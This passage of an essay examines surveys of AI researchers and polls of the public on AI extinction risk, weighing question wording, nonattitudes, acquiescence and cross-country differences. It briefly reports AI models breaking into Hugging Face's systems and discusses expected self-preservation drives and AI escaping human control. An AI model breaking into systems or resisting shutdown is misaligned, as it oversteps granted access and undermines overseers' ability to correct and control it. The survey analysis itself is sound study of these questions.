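Researchers' estimates of the danger barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. Their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median answer to the basic extinction question stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. Researchers seem to have learned from the new models that AI was improving faster than they had thought, but not much about whether it would cause human extinction.

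Thinking about the issue made a little more difference. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them.

The paper also contains a much more striking comparison, which seems to be a mistake. It gives the following shares of researchers who put more than 10% on an extremely good or extremely bad long-run outcome:

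| Outcome | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely bad | 34% | 71% |

But the paper also gives a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome among people who had thought a lot, which is impossible if 71% of them answered more than 10%. The 41% and the 71% were probably swapped. If so, 41% of those who had thought a lot saw a substantial chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of the others, which fits the 38% for all researchers. People who had thought more would then be slightly more inclined to expect extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

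### Tools and agents among the experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters of beliefs that closely resemble the tool intuition and the danger intuition. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could switch them off and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field asked for agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and these are the averages:

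| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups disagree much more about whether people could turn AI off than about whether it will want to preserve itself. So the experts may disagree more about control than about goals. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

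Field also asked how well people knew certain technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with almost any goal will pursue subgoals such as staying alive. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that people overstate the risks. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising systems more capable than ourselves, only 15% thought we could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

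### Does learning the arguments cause the worry?

People who know more about instrumental convergence tend to reject the claim that people overstate the risks of AI, but the correlation is weak (−0.23). Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The worry could also come first, since people who fear AI have a reason to read about it.

A third possibility is that the safety researchers produce most of the correlation by themselves. They know the terms because of their job, and they presumably chose the job because they were worried. To see how much this could matter, suppose familiarity makes no difference to anyone's opinion within either group, safety researchers or everyone else. The correlation in the whole sample would then be:

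r = p(1 − p) × (gap in familiarity) × (gap in opinion) / (product of the two standard deviations)

Here p is the share of safety researchers, about 9%. Their agreement that people overstate the risks was about 1.8 points below everyone else's, and the standard deviation of the answers was 1.19. If they scored 2 points higher on familiarity, with a standard deviation of 1.3 (both guesses), then:

r = −(0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.8) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

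So a few safety researchers could account for most of Field's correlation even if learning the term had never changed anyone's mind. A simple test would be to recalculate the correlation without them.

Field's survey also included an experiment in which each person read one of four texts, assigned at random. The texts included an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much, which counts against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People also learn much less from a short excerpt than from studying a field.

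The audience at the Harvard talk provides a little more evidence. Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between how much people knew about the arguments before the talk and how much risk they saw before it, but people who had studied the arguments and lost interest probably didn't attend. A convincing test would follow machine learning students for several years, teach the safety arguments to a randomly chosen half, and see whether the two groups' views differed.

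### What have later surveys added?

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Karanam, one of the team, gave the result in the title of an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, objects that only 4% of the people contacted responded and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

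The two results may be compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about other things. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public for newer estimates in May and June 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts gave these median probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years:

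| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can't use these figures to say whether experts have become more worried since 2023, because the earlier question was about extinction or disempowerment and didn't specify a pace. But they show how much of the worry depends on capability. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times as high if AI soon matches the best humans. So two experts who agree on what such an AI would do could give very different estimates because one expects it much sooner.

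### Are experts more relaxed than the public?

Surveys are often about AI in general. Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of US-based AI experts.

| View of AI | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life | 47% | 11% |
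| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

Experts may be more optimistic about AI because they understand it better. But people who like a technology are also more likely to make a career of it, and those who do are more likely to profit from it. Three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Pew Research Center warns that the expert figures represent only the experts who responded.

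Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still doubt that it is safe. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Experts are more pessimistic than the public about some specific harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Many of the forecasters expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Experts' judgment deserves more trust on these harms than on extinction, because smaller failures of the same kind already happen and people can learn from them.

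### False pictures that experience corrects

In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. One of Field's respondents complained that people imagine AI becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans, as in films. Someone who has trained a language model knows that it doesn't come to life when nobody is running it, which should remove any fear based on imagining that it does.

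The same experience also undermines the idea that AI is an ordinary program that does what its programmers wrote. In the 2023 survey, 82% of researchers thought it likely that at least some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% said that some would often behave in ways that surprise people. Only 20% thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. Acting to gain power was the only one of 11 traits to which the median researcher gave less than an even chance.

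### How the same work can mislead

People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing, which Kahneman and Klein call attribute substitution. Asked whether a superintelligence could escape human control, someone who spent the morning fixing a model's silly mistakes may instead answer whether that model could. One of Field's respondents argued that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Even if that were true, future models might have them.

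Builders who have watched one supposed barrier after another fall can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that every barrier will. Another of Field's respondents rejected that reasoning, pointing out that it would also imply that transistors will eventually become impossibly small.

Field mentions the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches, which helps explain these opposite errors. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems, while the philosophical approach considers the limiting case of very advanced systems, sometimes without much detail. Practical experience mainly improves the engineering approach. It can show that a proposed path to disaster relies on something current models don't do, but not that later models will never do it.

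### Who becomes an expert?

People who build AI could be less worried about it than other people even if their work never changed anyone's mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 computer science graduates think advanced AI is dangerous. If half of these 300 decide against building it, and so do a tenth of the other 700, then 150 worried people and 630 unworried people enter the field. The share who are worried falls from 30% to 19% before any of them has trained a model.

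Selection works the other way in AI safety, where worry about AI is a reason to apply for a job. We would therefore expect safety researchers to be more worried than other builders, and the difference tells us little about who is right. The 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues had a similar limit. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its concerned group were all domain experts and its sceptics were mainly superforecasters, but the organisers had brought them together because they disagreed.

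Money and status may influence people after they have chosen a career. Engineers paid to build AI have a reason to think it safe, while safety researchers funded to study its dangers have a reason to think them serious. If company pay strongly suppressed worry, industry researchers should give lower risk estimates than academics. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for extinction was 5% in both groups. Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to say that people overstate the risks, but there seem to have been only 14 of them, so the 0.3-point gap is weak evidence. This comparison wouldn't reveal incentives that academics and company researchers share, such as wanting to think well of their life's work.

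### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Field cites Hinton and Bengio as arguing that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and LeCun as putting the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%. Three people are too few to show how common each view is among experts, but their disagreement shows that expertise in neural networks doesn't guarantee that someone will find the danger obvious, or that they will dismiss it as absurd.

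A wider group of experts shows the same pattern. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported broad agreement that the AI of the time couldn't permanently escape human control, but no consensus on how likely this was for later systems, which the experts couldn't yet examine.

Technical knowledge still matters to parts of the dispute. LeCun and Hinton disagree about whether AI will try to preserve itself, which depends partly on what training does to a system, and researchers can investigate that by building agents and watching them. But LeCun's confidence in countermeasures relies on a view of history and institutions, and Hinton's hope for a motherly AI relies on a comparison that any parent can judge as well as he can.

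## What do polls about AI and human extinction measure?

If any parent can judge some of the relevant comparisons as well as Hinton can, it would help to know what the public thinks. The share of Americans who seem to expect or fear human extinction from AI ranges from 27% to 73% across many polls.

The longest series began in April 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. YouGov has since repeated the question, including in YouGov (2025) and its spring 2026 survey. The table also includes a Yahoo/YouGov poll reported in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, a poll of voters from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and three polls from September 2026. Public First ran one of these for Politico, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of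 Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The other two come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll. Words in quotation marks come from the question or the published summary.

| Date | Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | 20,810 adults | Concern over "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% concerned |
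| April 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 citizens | Almost the same, after different questions | 46% concerned |
| March 2025 | YouGov | About 1,100 citizens | As in April 2023 | 37% concerned |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 1,112 citizens | As in April 2023 | 43% concerned |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | 1,770 adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 citizens | As in April 2023 | 45% concerned |
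| May–June 2026 | The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| September 2026 | CBS News | Americans | Worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people" | Most worried |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |

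Concern in YouGov's surveys was about as high in spring 2026 as it had been three years earlier, although AI had improved enormously in between. The rise from 37% in 2025 to 45% in 2026 therefore looks less dramatic in the full series.

### Why do the totals differ so much?

Suppose Eva thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. She would probably tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned AI could threaten human survival, and tell The Argument that extinction isn't likely. Politico's question is harder for her to answer, because 5% is a low probability, but most people would consider a 5% chance of everyone dying a huge risk. The same belief could put her on either side of these polls' totals.

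"Concerned" is probably the vaguest word pollsters use. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, lists three things people could mean by it: how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. When it asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all. The same month, 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so some people who called themselves concerned must have worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life.

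Some people who say they are "concerned" about human survival may also mean that they don't like where AI is going, rather than that they expect it to kill everyone. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026), 80% of the 1,397 adults in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll were concerned about AI. That is not much higher than the 73% who said in September that they were concerned about human survival.

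"Could" is easier to agree with than "will". Quinnipiac's summary describes systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, while YouGov asks about the possibility that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. Part of the 28-point gap between their 2026 results also comes from people who gave no opinion, who made up 18% of YouGov's respondents but only 2% of Quinnipiac's. Without them, the concerned share is 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, a gap of 20 points. YouGov's respondents answer online, where they can click "not sure". Quinnipiac used live telephone interviewers in July, according to the method statement from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and people may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they have no view.

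Wording may not explain all of the remaining 20 points, because opinion may also have shifted between the two surveys. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and by September several leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Polls that ask whether extinction is "likely" set a higher bar, but their results are inconsistent too. In April 2023, 44% told YouGov, which set no time limit, that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Someone who thinks AI will probably wipe out humanity, but not within 50 years, could answer yes to YouGov and no to both of Rethink Priorities' questions.

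The polls also cover different outcomes. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought such AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects good safeguards, or who thinks extinction is impossible, could still agree with that.

Even a fear of extinction needn't come from the danger intuition. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So someone who thinks of AI purely as a tool could be among the 73%.

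### One question, several headlines

The result a journalist reports from Politico's poll depends heavily on which answers they add together. In the poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. The remaining 15% presumably gave an answer in between or weren't sure.

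| Answers counted | Total | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | One American in six is almost certain AI could destroy humanity |
| Almost certain or significant | 37% | Over a third see a significant risk |
| Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | Most see at least a moderate risk |
| Everyone except those who said very small or none | 78% | Nearly four in five won't dismiss the risk |

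Each headline is defensible, though the last one counts the 15% as people who take the risk seriously, when they may not have known what to say. The choice of which answers to count changes the total by 61 percentage points, far more than the poll's margin of error of 2.2 points.

An editor who wanted to reassure readers could also print 63%, because 37% called the risk almost certain or significant and 63% did not. Both 63% figures include the 26% who said "moderate", and it isn't clear whether those people should count as worried.

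Some headlines also changed what people had said. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a judgment about the size of a risk as fear, and Landymore's headline reported it as terror. People can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of it, as most drivers do.

### Answers from people with no opinion

Some of the people in these totals may have had no opinion until a pollster asked for one. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers nonattitudes. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same survey questions about politics in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have.

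Suppose that a share s of the public has a firm opinion and everyone else answers at random. The share who take the same side twice is then:

s + (1 − s)/2

Setting this equal to 13/20, or 65%, gives s = 30%. On this simple model, seven people in ten had no real opinion. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, later argued that much of the instability came from vague questions, which people with real opinions could read differently on different days. That may well apply to questions about whether people are "concerned".

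George Bishop and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980). They asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. There was no such law, but about a third gave an opinion on it. When interviewers began by asking people whether they had an opinion on the matter, fewer than one in ten said they did.

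Unlike a made-up law, AI was something most Americans had heard a good deal about by 2026, but many knew little about the abilities that matter most to the question of extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under half of adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could accurately assess its ability to avoid being shut down. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) also reported that people's knowledge of AI didn't match how much they thought they knew. Rethink Priorities warned that questions like its own might elicit "pseudo-opinions".

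Random answers alone can't explain the highest and lowest totals, because they pull totals towards 50%. If a share s of Quinnipiac's respondents had firm opinions, all of them concerned, and the rest split evenly, the total would be s + (1 − s)/2, which reaches 73% only if s is at least 46%. By the same reasoning, at least 46% of The Argument's voters must have had a firm view that extinction is not likely. YouGov's 45% is much easier to produce with random answers. If only 30% of its respondents had real opinions and the others answered at random, just a third of those with real opinions would have to be concerned.

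An overall figure can stay steady even when individuals change their opinions. Rutgers asked people whether they were confident that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure hardly moved from 46%. Random answers don't explain these opposite shifts by party. Many people may have based their answers on which party held the White House.

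The gap between parties also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Donald Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a wider gap that same month on a less extreme question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

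### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Some people tend to agree with a survey statement whatever it says, which is called acquiescence. In an experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one random group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. They asked another random group whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% did. The two shares add up to 117%, but they couldn't have added up to much more than 100% if people had answered only on the basis of their opinions. Schuman and Presser describe the experiment in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), and recommend asking people to choose between two opposing statements.

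The Yahoo/YouGov poll looks vulnerable to the same problem. It presented statements about AI and asked how likely each was to come true:

| Statement | Somewhat or very likely |
|---|---|
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 64% |
| AI will become too advanced for humans to control | 63% |
| AI will never surpass human intelligence | 61% |
| AI will help to solve problems like cancer and climate change | 60% |
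| AI will destroy humanity | 53% |

The statements are in tension, yet a majority called each one likely. In October 2025, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, though only 43% had told YouGov in June that they were concerned about it. People may tend to say "likely" to every item in a list of bold statements about AI. That seems more plausible than one in ten people expecting AI to destroy humanity without being concerned about it. The statement about destroying humanity did get the least agreement, so people weren't ignoring the content altogether.

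YouGov's second survey in April 2023 allows a rough estimate of how much this matters for its own question. It asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, including asteroids, a worldwide inability to have children, and an alien invasion, which concerned 25% of people. One in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. If all of these people would have said they were concerned about anything, excluding them would lower the share concerned about AI from 46% to (46 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 40%, leaving most of the concern in place. This correction could be too small if some people agreed with seven or eight items out of habit, or too large if some really worry about all nine.

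### Likely to kill us, but not a top issue

In the poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did rank it there.

By these figures, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to treat AI as a leading political issue. About 2 in 27 of them, or 7%, put it in their top two issues, compared with about 4 in 73, or 5%, of the other voters. Given the rounding, there may be no difference.

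People may rank AI below the cost of living because they answered "likely" without having thought about it. This explanation fits the numbers well, but the numbers would also fit many real beliefs. In 2023, 66% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and in Rethink Priorities' poll 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, compared with 4% for AI. Presumably few voters would name nuclear weapons among their top two issues in an ordinary election year, but we wouldn't conclude that they have no opinion about nuclear war.

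Another explanation is that the worry is real but distant. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives. The same poll found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular but didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. Rethink Priorities' results also support this explanation, since more than twice as many people expected extinction within 50 years as within 10.

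People may also think they can do nothing about extinction. Rethink Priorities found that daily worry was more closely related to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting extinction. It suggests that people might dwell more on harms such as losing a job than on extinction because these harms are easier to imagine and prepare for. For example, one truck driver quoted by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, pictured self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

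But Americans don't seem resigned to losing control of AI. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Few Americans told AP-NORC that either party was better at handling AI, so voters who want it kept under control may have little reason to call it a top voting issue.

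Distance seems the best supported of the three explanations, but they can all be true of different people, or even of the same person. A ranking of issues can't show which explanations apply to whom. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people when they expect the disaster, whether they think governments could prevent it, and, some months later, whether they still expect it. The 6% figure also predates the Hugging Face incident and the warnings of September 2026, so it may be out of date.

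### Did the first question create the worry?

When YouGov published its first result in April 2023, critics suspected that the survey had put the idea into people's heads. Just before the question about extinction, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether people supported a pause in AI development. The question about the pause mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second survey of 1,000 people with several changes:

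1. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the question about extinction.
2. It began by asking how likely humanity was to end within various periods, from 10 years to a million, whatever the cause.
3. It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes.
4. It let people say that AI couldn't possibly end the human race, and only asked the others how concerned they were.

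In the second survey, one person in ten said human extinction from AI was impossible. But 46% were very or somewhat concerned about it, the same total as in the first survey. The share who were very concerned went from 19% to 18%, and the share who were somewhat concerned went from 27% to 28%.

This is good evidence that the original result didn't depend on the alarming questions before it. It isn't conclusive, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects might have cancelled out. For instance, removing the talk of profound risks might have lowered concern, while starting with questions about the end of humanity might have raised it. Mentioning a particular cause also apparently makes people more concerned. Before the survey named any causes, only 43% were concerned about humanity ending, but 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it.

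YouGov also tested the wording of the pause question by giving each person one of three versions at random:

| Version | Support a pause | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' warning only | 61% | 19% |
| Warning plus critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

With about 330 people per version, differences this small could easily be due to chance. So the wording of an argument made little difference to support for a pause, at least among the versions YouGov tried.

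Neither test rules out nonattitudes. If a thousand people each toss a coin on Monday and another thousand do so on Friday, the number of heads will be nearly the same. A stable total counts against the idea that the survey led people to a particular answer, but it can't show that each person would give the same answer again.

The second survey also found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Random answers wouldn't produce a gap that large. Age could explain part of it, so the gap doesn't show that using AI makes people worry. Adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65 (60% against 30%), and they probably used AI more. But the concern clearly didn't come mainly from people who had never used AI.

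### Two per cent or one in 30 million?

Asking for a number may solve fewer of these problems than one might expect. "5% by 2100" means the same thing to everyone, but the numbers people give depend enormously on how the pollster asks for them.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks*, its report on the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. It first asked for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample ten examples of chances, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". These were the median answers:

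| Event by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

According to the second set of answers, extinction from AI is a hundred times less likely than being killed by lightning, and a third as likely as a random baby becoming president. The graduates are unlikely to have become that much more optimistic between the two surveys.

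The institute changed the examples and the answer format together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The examples may have lowered people's answers, since several described extremely rare events. Switching from percentages to odds may have lowered them too, because 1% feels like the smallest percentage worth writing, while "1 in 100" sounds like a serious chance. A clean test would randomly assign people to four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (rare or everyday).

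Percentages don't give consistent results either. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%. That was more than seven times the median among the institute's graduates.

The median for AI was a similar fraction of the median for all causes in both of the institute's formats, two-fifths when people gave percentages and half when they gave odds. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other threats, but almost no sense of how probable any of them is. I think we should therefore pay more attention to comparisons in these polls, such as AI ranking fifth of YouGov's nine threats in 2023, and much less to any single number.

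The finding is also a reason for caution about expert surveys, which nearly always ask for percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so the format may affect them less, but the institute tested the second format only on the public.

### What would a good question contain?

A better survey would first find out who has an opinion, as Bishop's interviewers did. It could then ask people to choose between opposing views instead of agreeing or disagreeing with one. For example:

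1. "Some people think advanced AI might one day cause human extinction. Others think it never will. Have you thought about this enough to have an opinion?"
2. "Which is closer to your view: AI will probably cause human extinction by 2100, or AI will probably not cause human extinction by 2100?"
3. "How likely do you think it is that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?"
4. "If it did happen, which would be the more likely cause: people using AI as a weapon, or AI acting against people's wishes?"

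Each question should offer "don't know" as an ordinary answer, and a random half of the sample should see the opposing views in reverse order. The date matters because, without it, some people may answer about the next decade and others about the next million years, and their answers can't be compared. The last question separates people with the danger intuition from people who think of AI as a dangerous tool.

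The third question needs a scale that shows percentages and odds side by side and has room for very small chances:

- No chance at all
- Less than 1 in 1 million (0.0001%)
- 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 (0.01%)
- 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 (1%)
- 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 (10%)
- 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 (50%)
- More than 1 in 2
- Don't know

Even this scale could mislead, because people who are unsure tend to choose an option near the middle, which here is less than 1%. Pollsters could check for this by giving some respondents a scale with fewer small options. If answers shifted toward the new middle, the list of options would be influencing them. Pollsters could also ask about nuclear war and pandemics on the same scale, since comparisons seem more reliable than absolute numbers.

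The pollster should then ask the same people the same questions again a few months later. This is practical. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a panel of Americans many of the same questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and kept 93% of its participants. The pollster could then use Converse's model to estimate how many people have firm opinions. If 80% took the same side on the second question both times, the estimate would be 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 60%. Some people will have changed their minds for good reasons, especially if there was a serious AI incident between the interviews, so the pollster should ask those who switched why they did.

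## Do intuitions about AI danger differ between cultures?

The respondents in the polls about extinction were mostly Americans, so the polls can't show how people elsewhere see the danger. If it is obvious that creating beings smarter than humans is dangerous, people in Seoul and Nairobi should find it obvious too. The same goes for the claim that software is a tool and so can't wipe out humanity.

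International surveys find large differences between countries in attitudes to AI. But most of these surveys ask whether AI makes people nervous, whether it will bring benefits, or whether people trust it. Someone could answer all three questions without having considered what would happen if AI became smarter than us.

### Machines that can think

One early question comes fairly close to the danger intuition. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, which Gallup runs for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, interviewers asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Oxford researchers analysed the answers of 154,195 people in 142 countries. They concluded that people in the West were more worried than people in the East, according to Oxford Internet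 Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study*. The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* gives some of the regional figures:

| Region | AI will mostly harm |
|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 49% |
| North America | 47% |
| Europe | 43% |
| Southeast Asia | 25% |
| East Asia | 11% |

In China the figure was only 9%. The question described machines that think and decide, so East Asians were probably not calm just because they were picturing ordinary software.

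In 2021, Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries a similar question. Worldwide, 39% expected AI mostly to help and 28% expected it mostly to harm, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*. East Asia was again the most optimistic region, with 57% expecting help and 13% harm. But the foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 51% of people in Eastern Africa expected harm. Worry about AI is therefore not limited to rich Western countries.

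### Excited or concerned?

The most detailed comparison is Pew's 25-country survey, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It also asked how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

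| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 2% | 37% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 0% | 65% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% | 36% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% | 3% | 22% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 1% | 64% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% | 57% |
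| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 10% | 54% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% | 46% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% | 72% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% | 55% |

People in the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain are more worried about AI than people in Japan and South Korea. But Italians, Brazilians and Greeks are about as worried as Americans, so speaking English has little to do with the difference. The Japanese also aren't especially enthusiastic, with 16% mainly excited, the same as the median for all 25 countries surveyed. They are less worried than Americans mostly because more of them have mixed feelings.

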